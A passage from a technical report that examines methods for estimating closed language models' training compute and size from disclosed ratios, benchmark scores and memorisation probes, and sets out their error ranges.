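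Choosing the wrong tier is therefore as serious an error for an outsider as ignoring overtraining. Suppose a closed flagship resembles Llama 3.1 405B and its training compute is known. Applying the 8B model's ratio of tokens to parameters would give a size estimate one-seventh of the true value, while the 20-to-1 rule would give one only 1.4 times the true value.

### What closed developers have disclosed

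The clearest statement from a closed developer is in *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its Gemini 1.0 models. Google used the Chinchilla method to set the number of training tokens for the largest models, but trained the smaller ones on "significantly more tokens to improve performance for a given inference budget", citing the first Llama models as a precedent. So at least one closed developer deliberately overtrained its smaller models, for the reason theory predicts.

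The report contains no token counts, and it gives sizes only for the two smallest models, the Nano models for phones, which have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. It also leaves unclear whether Pro, the middle model, was overtrained. Google describes Pro as optimised for cost and speed, which suggests heavy overtraining, but the report refers to "the largest models" in the plural, and Ultra is the only other size, so Pro may be one of them. The statement shows that Google treated its flagship differently in 2023, when far fewer people used these models, and Google may since have started overtraining flagships too.

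Google, which runs one of the largest closed services, has been more open about Gemma, its open-weight family. It trained the Gemma 3 models on 519 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. However, Google chose the Gemma sizes for people who run models on their own hardware, and it trained the models by distillation, in which a larger model supplies probabilities for many possible next tokens. Ordinary text supplies only the token that came next. The smaller model therefore learns more from each token under distillation, so the Gemma ratios are not directly comparable with those of models trained on text alone.

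OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It lists 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters for the larger model, and 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion for the smaller. The card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens", but it reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller.

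The H100-hours give an estimate of the number of training tokens. Meta reported about 400 trillion operations a second per H100 for much of Llama 3.1 405B's training. At that speed, 2.1 million H100-hours comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by six times the active parameters gives 98 trillion tokens, or about 19,000 per active parameter. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because training sparse models usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training dense ones, and the hours may include reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily on these models.

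| Share of Meta's speed | Share of hours spent on pre-training | Training tokens | Per active parameter | Per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98T | 19,000 | 840 |
| 50% | 100% | 49T | 9,600 | 420 |
| 25% | 100% | 25T | 4,800 | 210 |
| 25% | 50% | 12T | 2,400 | 105 |

Even the bottom row gives an overtraining factor of 120 using active parameters, or about 5 using total parameters. Applying the 20-to-1 rule to the active count would give about 100 billion training tokens, which the phrase "trillions of tokens" alone rules out.

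The two gpt-oss models also break the pattern in most families, where the smaller model has more training tokens per active parameter. If the chips ran equally fast and OpenAI divided the hours in the same way for both models, the smaller one was trained on about a seventh as many tokens. The larger model would then have about five times as many tokens per active parameter, but the two would be within about 25% of each other per total parameter. OpenAI may have scaled the data with total size, but other explanations are possible, such as more reinforcement learning for the larger model or distillation for the smaller one.

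xAI's release of Grok-1 is less useful. The weights settled the size of a model that had until then been closed: 314 billion total and 79 billion active parameters. But xAI did not publish the amount of training data. Epoch AI's speculative figure would mean 20 tokens per total parameter and 79 per active parameter. That is an estimate for a formerly closed model, so using it to support estimates for other closed models would be circular.

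### How far the open ratios carry over to closed models

The best comparison for a closed flagship is a large open-weight model whose developer also sells access to it. DeepSeek and Moonshot both do this, so they bear serving costs much as a closed company does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* repeatedly justifies design choices by the cost of serving. For instance, DeepSeek halved the parameters active during prompt reading because automated agents send models far more text than they receive in return. These comparisons are also recent enough to be useful, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

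The large mixture-of-experts models above, from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, have roughly 400 to 2,800 tokens per active parameter and 16 to 150 per total parameter. If a closed flagship falls in the same range, applying the 20-to-1 rule to its true training compute would overestimate its active parameters by a factor of 4.5 to 12. Because the ratios per active parameter span a sevenfold range, its active parameter count would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.6 even if the compute were known exactly.

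Small open models are a worse guide to closed models, because developers often size them to fit the user's hardware. OpenAI compressed the gpt-oss models so that the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The K2-Horizon developers matched each size to a class of device, from phones to servers. A company that serves a closed model from its own data centres has no such limit, so it may choose a larger model with a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters. This objection applies little to the largest open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3, which hardly any private user has.

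Pricing also gives closed companies a reason to overtrain their flagships less. A company that sells its best model at a premium expects to serve fewer tokens and earns more from each, so it can afford to serve a model with more parameters. If it also uses the flagship to train smaller models, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, the cost of serving the flagship matters less. Google's 2023 policy fits this reasoning. But open developers sell premium models too. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. For a closed company's most expensive model, the lower end of the range therefore seems more plausible than the upper end, while a cheap, fast model from the same company could well exceed 2,800.

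Closed developers, however, may be able to train on more than the 30 to 45 trillion tokens used in the largest open training runs, because they can buy licences, keep their users' conversations where their terms allow it, and spend more on synthetic text. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would have a ratio of 1,000 tokens per active parameter, about 1.5 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

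Distillation makes the ratio of training tokens to parameters less informative. A company with a strong unreleased model can use it to teach a smaller one, which then reaches a given level of ability with fewer tokens than an open model of the same size would need. An outsider who compared the smaller model with open models of similar ability would overestimate its training tokens, its size, or both. The formula 6 × N × D would also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which could be many times the compute used to train the smaller model.

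## Training compute estimated from benchmark scores

Outsiders can't measure a closed model's loss, but they can see its scores on public benchmarks. Benchmark imputation estimates the model's training compute by comparing those scores with the scores of models whose compute is known. The method doesn't use the 20-to-1 rule, but it does assume that the closed model gets the same scores from the same compute as the comparison models. Overtraining is one of several reasons this assumption may be false.

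### From scores to FLOP

Epoch AI treats benchmarks as a last resort. Its researchers count operations if a developer has published N and D, and otherwise multiply chip-hours by the chips' speed. For many leading models of 2024 they could do neither. So Epoch AI collected scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, both for those models and for others with known compute. For each test, the researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of score (s) against training compute (C). In its simplest form, with a and b as fitted constants, the curve is

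s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

Turning this round gives the compute that a closed model's score implies:

log C = (log(s/(1 − s)) − a) / b

Each test gives its own estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Small differences in benchmark score change the compute estimate a lot. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. A score 3.6 points higher therefore doubles the estimate, and on a test with 198 questions, chance alone can easily produce that difference. Scores on MATH Level 5 rise faster, by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend is noisier.

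Test scores are also uninformative about compute at both ends of the curve. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond. The curve flattens near the top, so a one-point error at a score of 90% shifts the logarithm of the compute estimate almost three times as far as it would at 50%. Taking the median across tests protects against an unusual result on one of them, such as a score inflated by questions that leaked into the training data, but not against anything that shifts all the scores together.

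### The Llama 3 cut-off and the estimates

Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. If the calibration included old, inefficient models, the curve would be too low, and a new model with a good score would seem to have needed more compute than it did. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only calibration models that scored at least as well for their compute, reasoning that the closed models were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

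This cut-off selects models partly by their scores, so it keeps models that did well by luck and drops those that did badly by luck. That raises the curve a little and lowers the estimates.

| Model | Imputed training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
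| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Other evidence exists for two of these. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending put GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). That range extends much further below the imputed figure than above it, so the imputed figure may be too high. For GPT-4.5, it may be too low. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the imputed amount.

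In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) define a model's "f-equivalent FLOPs" as the compute that a reference family, f, would need to match its performance, and they use Llama 2 as the reference. Epoch AI's imputed figures are equivalents of the same kind, with Llama 3 and its more efficient contemporaries as the reference. They equal the true compute only if the closed developer was exactly as efficient as that group.

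### Testing the method on models with known compute

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving models out of the calibration and estimating their training compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Tokens per parameter are added here for comparison.

| Model left out | Tokens per parameter | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
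|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 390 (active) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 96 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 248 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2× too high |
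| Llama 3.1 405B (whole family left out) | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2× too high |

The result for Llama 3 8B fits the theory, since it is by far the most overtrained model in the table and its estimate is too low. The 70B result doesn't fit. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts an estimate 1.7 times too low against compute-optimal reference models, and no error against reference models with about 214 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to that of the Qwen models that stayed in the calibration. The actual estimate was 3.2 times too high.

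An error that large in compute corresponds to only about 6 points on GPQA Diamond. Overtraining should have an even smaller effect on the 70B model's score, under 3 points. Seven rows, two of them for the same model, are too few to settle whether an effect that small exists. They do show that something else can outweigh it, because the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size and slightly more overtrained, was also too high.

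The choice of calibration models also affects the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, it falls from 4.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁵ when the other Llama models are kept in the calibration set, probably because the 70B model's high scores raise the fitted curve.

The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the K2-Horizon comparison described earlier suggests that such models score like dense models trained with far more compute. Overtraining should have made the estimate too low, so sparsity, or something else about DeepSeek's methods, must have raised it by more than overtraining lowered it.

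### Data, distillation and post-training

Better training data raises a compute estimate based on benchmark scores, just as extra compute does. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares small models trained on several datasets with everything else kept the same. The best model, trained on a trillion tokens of the filtered web dataset Nemotron-CC-HQ, scored close to the published SmolLM2-1.7B with much less compute. Using SmolLM2 as the reference would therefore have overestimated the new model's compute.

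The same thing happens with large models. Judging by benchmark scores, the natural estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would be that of the similarly capable V4-Pro. That estimate is 2.3 times too high, even though V4.1-Flash was trained on four times as many tokens per active parameter as V4-Pro, which should make the estimate too low.

Distillation also makes imputed compute figures too high if they are meant to describe only the final training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. GPT-4o mini scores 1.66 on this scale and Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67, so imputation should give them about the same compute. It gave 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Opus, but Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o mini is 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation from a larger model could explain the gap, but so could a better overall training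 recipe. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated how capability depends on compute.

This explanation seems unlikely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its training involved no larger or more expensive model. For models that did have such help, Epoch AI asks in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that generated its training data. If it should, the higher estimate may be closer to the truth.

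Post-training affects scores on some tests far more than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares base models' scores with the best scores reached by fine-tuned models of similar pre-training compute. The base models were already close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but well below them on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Knowledge tests should therefore give steadier estimates of pre-training compute than maths tests.

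Reasoning models are the extreme case. They go through much more reinforcement learning, and they write long chains of thought before answering, which raises their scores without any further training. Because of these chains of thought, Epoch AI did not apply the method to OpenAI's o1 and o3 or to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the other models, and progress since their release would have made its compute look too high.

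Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can fail badly, as it does for GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Ho and colleagues found that capability in the Llama families rises by an average of 0.168 when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, though the three Llama families differ so much that the figure could be anywhere from 16 to 106. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, and estimates that new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance.

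A model's scores can also be lower than its training compute would suggest. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. If so, imputing Grok 4's compute from its scores would underestimate it for a reason unrelated to its ratio of tokens to parameters.

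### How much of the bias the calibration absorbs

The error depends on how overtrained the closed model is relative to the reference models. Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are overtrained, so including them in the calibration removes part of the bias. The table shows the true compute that would fit GPT-4o's imputed figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the corrected law. The calculation assumes dense models and equally good methods.

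| Closed model's tokens per parameter | True compute if the calibration models have 40 | True compute if they have 214 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 40 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 214 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 670 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

When calibrated at 214 tokens per parameter, the compute estimate is within a factor of two for models trained at 20 to 670 tokens per parameter, an error smaller than the average in Epoch AI's test. The error stands out only for a much more overtrained model, and even at 2,000 tokens per parameter it is a factor of 3.6.

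However, the calibration may account for less than this for flagships. Most of the closed models scored near the top of the curve, where there are few points of comparison. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on only 39 tokens per parameter. If the calibration does account for less, the left-hand column is the better guide, and a closed flagship with 670 tokens per parameter would have used almost three times its imputed compute.

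A cheap, fast closed model is mostly compared with small open models, which are also heavily overtrained. Correcting both estimates by the same factor would therefore probably overcorrect the cheap model's.

### Using size and data separately

Epoch AI's curves follow a 2024 study by David Owen, which fitted one curve to models from all developers and let N and D affect the predicted score only through their product. Later work relaxes one or both of these restrictions.

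Ruan and colleagues allowed the relation between compute and capability to differ between model families. They reduced the scores of 77 base models from 21 families to a few underlying abilities, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. That ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family, but raw compute predicted it poorly across families. An outsider can therefore use this method to estimate a closed model's compute only if the compute of some models in its family is known, and usually it isn't known for any of them.

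Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, also separate N from D. They model each skill as

skill = family constant + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

The family constant captures data quality, post-training and anything else particular to a developer. The fit covered 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. Reasoning depended mostly on model size and only slightly on training tokens, while knowledge depended strongly on both.

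If that is right, an overtrained model should seem to have used less training compute when judged by reasoning tests than by knowledge tests. Instruction following may even have the opposite bias. In their fit, the best model for that skill at 10²¹ FLOP has 0.16 billion parameters and is trained on 1.04 trillion tokens, or 6,500 tokens per parameter. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would then be the one whose compute is underestimated. Taking a median over tests mixes these effects.

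Scores on three skills give three equations, which might in principle be enough to estimate both N and D if the constant for each skill were known. For a closed family, those three constants are also unknown, so there are five unknowns. Open-weight models from the same company, such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, could supply the constants only if the company built its closed models in much the same way. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same terms in N and D and would have the same problem.

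It is also unclear how much separating parameter count (N) from training tokens (D) improves predictions. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), separating them matched the models used for fitting more closely but did not significantly improve the prediction for the model trained with the most compute. That model had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter, so the test provides little evidence about predictions for heavily overtrained models.

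Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the main factor statistical methods extract from benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. If scores follow size more closely than training compute, compute estimates based on them will be too low for heavily overtrained models. Leaderboard data can't easily separate the two, because many developers train every model in a family on the same number of tokens, which makes compute proportional to size within the family.

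A more cautious approach estimates a lower bound on compute. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of open-weight models to fit curves of benchmark score against training compute, with about 98% of models scoring below the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curve is at 42% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A model that scores higher either used more compute or came from a developer with better methods than almost all open-weight developers. On four of the six tests, curves fitted to one period still held in the next, with coverage errors under two percentage points. On maths, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so bounds from maths tests soon go out of date. Overtraining does little harm to this approach because it only makes the true compute higher than the bound.

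### The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A developer knows its own figure. Outsiders who want to know which models the rule should cover have to estimate it, and Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold is an attempt to do so. It has 33 entries, which rest on very different kinds of evidence:

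| Basis | Entries |
|---|---|
| Benchmark imputation | 7: the models in the first table above |
| Imputation combined with other evidence | 2: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| Scaled up from the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| Comparison with other models and the developer's resources, with no figure | 8: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
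| Published details, hardware, cost or developers' statements | 14, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 |

Eleven of the 33 depend directly or indirectly on imputation, and another eight on a looser judgement about performance. Epoch AI labels the imputed figures "low-precision".

Imprecision of this kind matters little in a study of trends. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, it added 11 imputed estimates, and the result hardly changed. The imprecision matters more when judging whether a model exceeds a threshold. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale and 95% of them are smaller than a factor of five, as the leave-one-out test suggests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus each have about a 28% chance of being below 10²⁵ FLOP. The chance is about 17% for GPT-4 Turbo and 5% for GPT-4o.

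Overtraining creates the opposite risk, that the list omits a model above the threshold. If the calibration models had 214 tokens per parameter, a small closed model with 2,000 and an imputed figure of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would really have used 1.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's search could also miss such a model. For lesser-known developers, it looked for scores at least as high as those of the weakest early models known to exceed the threshold, and an overtrained model might score lower. Epoch AI directly reviewed the releases of Google, OpenAI, Meta and other companies with large computing resources, which limits the problem. It also names 22 other models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

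Epoch AI considers the training compute of o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be below 10²⁵ FLOP because the models are small. Developers can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more text, but the supply of text limits this. With 45 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, a model needs about 37 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training.

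### Estimates in 2026

The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, and leading models since then have mostly been reasoning models, to which these curves don't apply. Estimates of their training compute have to rely on hardware, costs and developers' statements instead. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on comments from Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For Grok-3, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the training time and the available hardware. Overtraining doesn't bias either method, because neither starts from the model's size or its abilities.

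An outsider could still build a new calibration from open-weight reasoning models, provided that the tests allowed all the models a similar amount of reasoning. But the known compute figures are becoming less reliable. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, plots recent models' scores against their training compute, but it has to assume that Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The compute figures also cover more training stages for some models than for others. Limite's own figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of a reasoning model's improvement.

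Compute is also harder to estimate for closed models trained with far more of it than the open-weight models. None of the 2025 and 2026 open-weight models tabulated earlier reached 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training. Grok-3 used almost 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came closest. To estimate the compute of a closed model trained at Grok-3's scale, an outsider would have to extend the curve far beyond its last calibration point, to scores where many tests are close to the maximum.

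## Model size estimated from memorised facts and texts

Better training methods distort benchmark imputation, and two papers from 2026 try to avoid this by testing only what a model has memorised. Better training can make a small model good at reasoning, because one general method can solve many problems. But reasoning alone can't establish that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. A model can recall that date only if it is stored in the model's parameters, which have limited capacity.

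### How much a parameter can hold

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites two measurements of how much a model can store. One used invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter, and a later one found about 3.6 bits in GPT-style models. Storing a founding year, if 500 years are plausible, takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at 2 bits each. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

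The amount a model has memorised puts a lower bound on its size, because the model needs enough parameters to store it all. The bound applies to total parameters, since a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in any of its experts.

Taken literally, the bound is far too weak to be useful. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each, the answers would all fit in about 6,000 parameters. An estimate in the trillions requires an assumption about how many other facts the model knows, because nobody can count them. Li assumes that models learn facts roughly in order of how often they appear in text, so a model that knows a very obscure fact probably knows most of the more common ones too. Larger models know rarer facts, and Li uses models of known size to work out how much rarer. The results are therefore estimates that can be too high or too low.

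### Questions from the familiar to the obscure

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six "landmark" models of increasing ability. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B does not. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six models answered correctly, such as which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). The hardest three tiers consist entirely of questions drawn from Wikidata and questions about the work of individual computer scientists. Another model grades the answers, and the tested model's accuracy, A, is the average of its seven tier scores.

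For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91):

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

N is the total parameter count in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so its estimated size is

N = 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 4,700 billion

or 4.7 trillion parameters. One more percentage point would raise that by 16%.

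Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Scores on reasoning tests track size much less closely. In the first version of the paper, which compared both kinds of test on the same 30 open models, the R² with the logarithm of size was 0.52 for GPQA Diamond and 0.90 for Li's questions.

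These figures probably understate the error for closed models. Li left roughly a tenth of the open models out of the fit because they refused too many questions or had lost knowledge in post-training, and an outsider doesn't know whether a given closed model has either problem.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the fit, total parameters predict accuracy better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an independent check of Li's first version, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) think this kind of comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and a range that narrow automatically lowers R². The typical prediction error in Li's first version was 1.49× with total parameters and 1.69× with active ones, so total parameters still seem the better choice,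 but only slightly.

| Closed model | Accuracy | Estimated total parameters | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7T | 1.5T–15.1T |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5T | 1.1T–11.2T |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0T | 0.9T–9.6T |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2T | 0.7T–6.9T |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 75.1% | 1.6T | 0.5T–5.1T |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1T | 0.3T–3.4T |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 584B | 183B–1.9T |
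| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236B | 74B–753B |

The largest estimates in this list are extrapolations beyond the largest open model in Li's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. That model is also an unreliable reference point, because the formula gives it 2.2 trillion parameters with thinking enabled and 181 billion without it, a twelvefold difference. Thinking usually has a much smaller effect. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, it added 2.3 points on average, enough to raise a size estimate by about 40%.

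### Scoring rules and refusals

The first version of Li's paper, published in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. It took a point off for each wrong answer. The paper described the scores as having no floor, but the code stopped any tier's score from falling below zero. Small models guess a lot, so the floor raised their scores and flattened the line relating accuracy to model size. As a result, each extra point of accuracy implied a larger jump in size.

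Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and 131 questions that had ambiguous or wrong answers. They then estimated GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They don't believe this number either, and offer it as evidence that the method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 under other scoring rules and calibration sets, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

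The July version, which has the formula and estimates above, removes the penalty. That is simpler, but it can't be confirmed as correct using the open models. Li found that varying the penalty from zero to two points changes R² by no more than 0.03, but changes the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three, depending on the developer.

When wrong answers aren't penalised, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that gives that response more readily looks smaller. With thinking turned off, the estimates for successive Claude Opus models fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to refusals, which became much more frequent in the later models.

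Refusals can greatly lower a size estimate, as an earlier pair of Claude models shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% and scored 51.1%. The formula gives 1.1 trillion parameters for the first and 49 billion for the second, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have made the successor 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds.

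### Predicting the next word of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a test that gives a model a fragment of a famous text and asks for the next word. This avoids questions that a cautious model might decline. Texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution appear many times in any large web collection, so every developer's model should have had the chance to memorise them.

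Nikolić tested each model on 37 famous texts, with four obscure texts as a baseline. The fragments came in six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Each model got 100 fragments of each length from each text, with five differently worded prompts per fragment, for a total of 123,000 queries. This gives 444 numbers per model, which are its accuracy on each famous text at each length, both as measured and after subtracting its accuracy on the obscure texts.

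Principal component analysis reduces the 444 numbers to one. It finds the weighted sum that differs most from model to model. Nikolić takes this sum, z, as an index of size and fits it to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

Raising z by 1 therefore multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size, so half the predicted size serves as a cautious lower bound.

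Nikolić gets another bound by comparing models in pairs. For each of the 37 texts, the test measures how much more accurate one model is than the other. If the two were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, so randomly flipping the signs of the differences shows how large a total lead could arise by chance. Nikolić calls a model larger if its actual lead is bigger than 95% of these random leads. About 91% of these judgements were correct for the dense models. A closed model's bound is the size of the largest dense model it beats, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

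Most closed models may be mixtures of experts, for which the dense formula underestimates total size. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the lower bounds were between 11% and 86% of the total size that Nikolić lists. The 86% figure, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is doubtful because Nikolić lists that model at 176 billion parameters, or 8 times 22 billion. Microsoft built it on Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some of their parameters, and Li gives Mixtral's total as 141 billion. The bound for WizardLM-2 is 151 billion, which is slightly too high, so the method passed 15 of the 16 tests.

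Next-word accuracy seems to survive post-training better than question-answering accuracy. The largest dense models in Nikolić's set are two versions of Hermes, which Nous Research made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B. Nikolić's formula estimates the size of both to within a factor of two. Li's formula gives 58 billion parameters for one and 22 billion for the other.

### Two pictures of OpenAI's models

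Nikolić applied the method to 21 closed models. The bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 104 billion for Qwen3.6 Max. OpenAI's models come out surprisingly small. In the table below, "dense equivalent" is the size Nikolić's formula gives before halving. The estimates for GPT-4o and the mini and nano models come from putting Li's published accuracies into Li's formula.

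| Model | Li's estimate | 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's dense equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390B | 120B–1.2T | 111B | 139B |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T | 680B–6.9T | 111B | 122B |
| GPT-5.3 | 1.1T | 330B–3.4T | 217B | 435B |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1T | 330B–3.4T | 111B | 163B |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500B | 160B–1.6T | 12B | 21B |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 340B | 110B–1.1T | 12B | 21B |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10B | 3B–32B | 2B | 4B |

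Li's estimates make GPT-4.1 more than five times the size of GPT-4o and twice the size of GPT-5.4. Nikolić gets the same bound for all three models and infers that OpenAI has kept to a strict parameter limit and improved its models in other ways.

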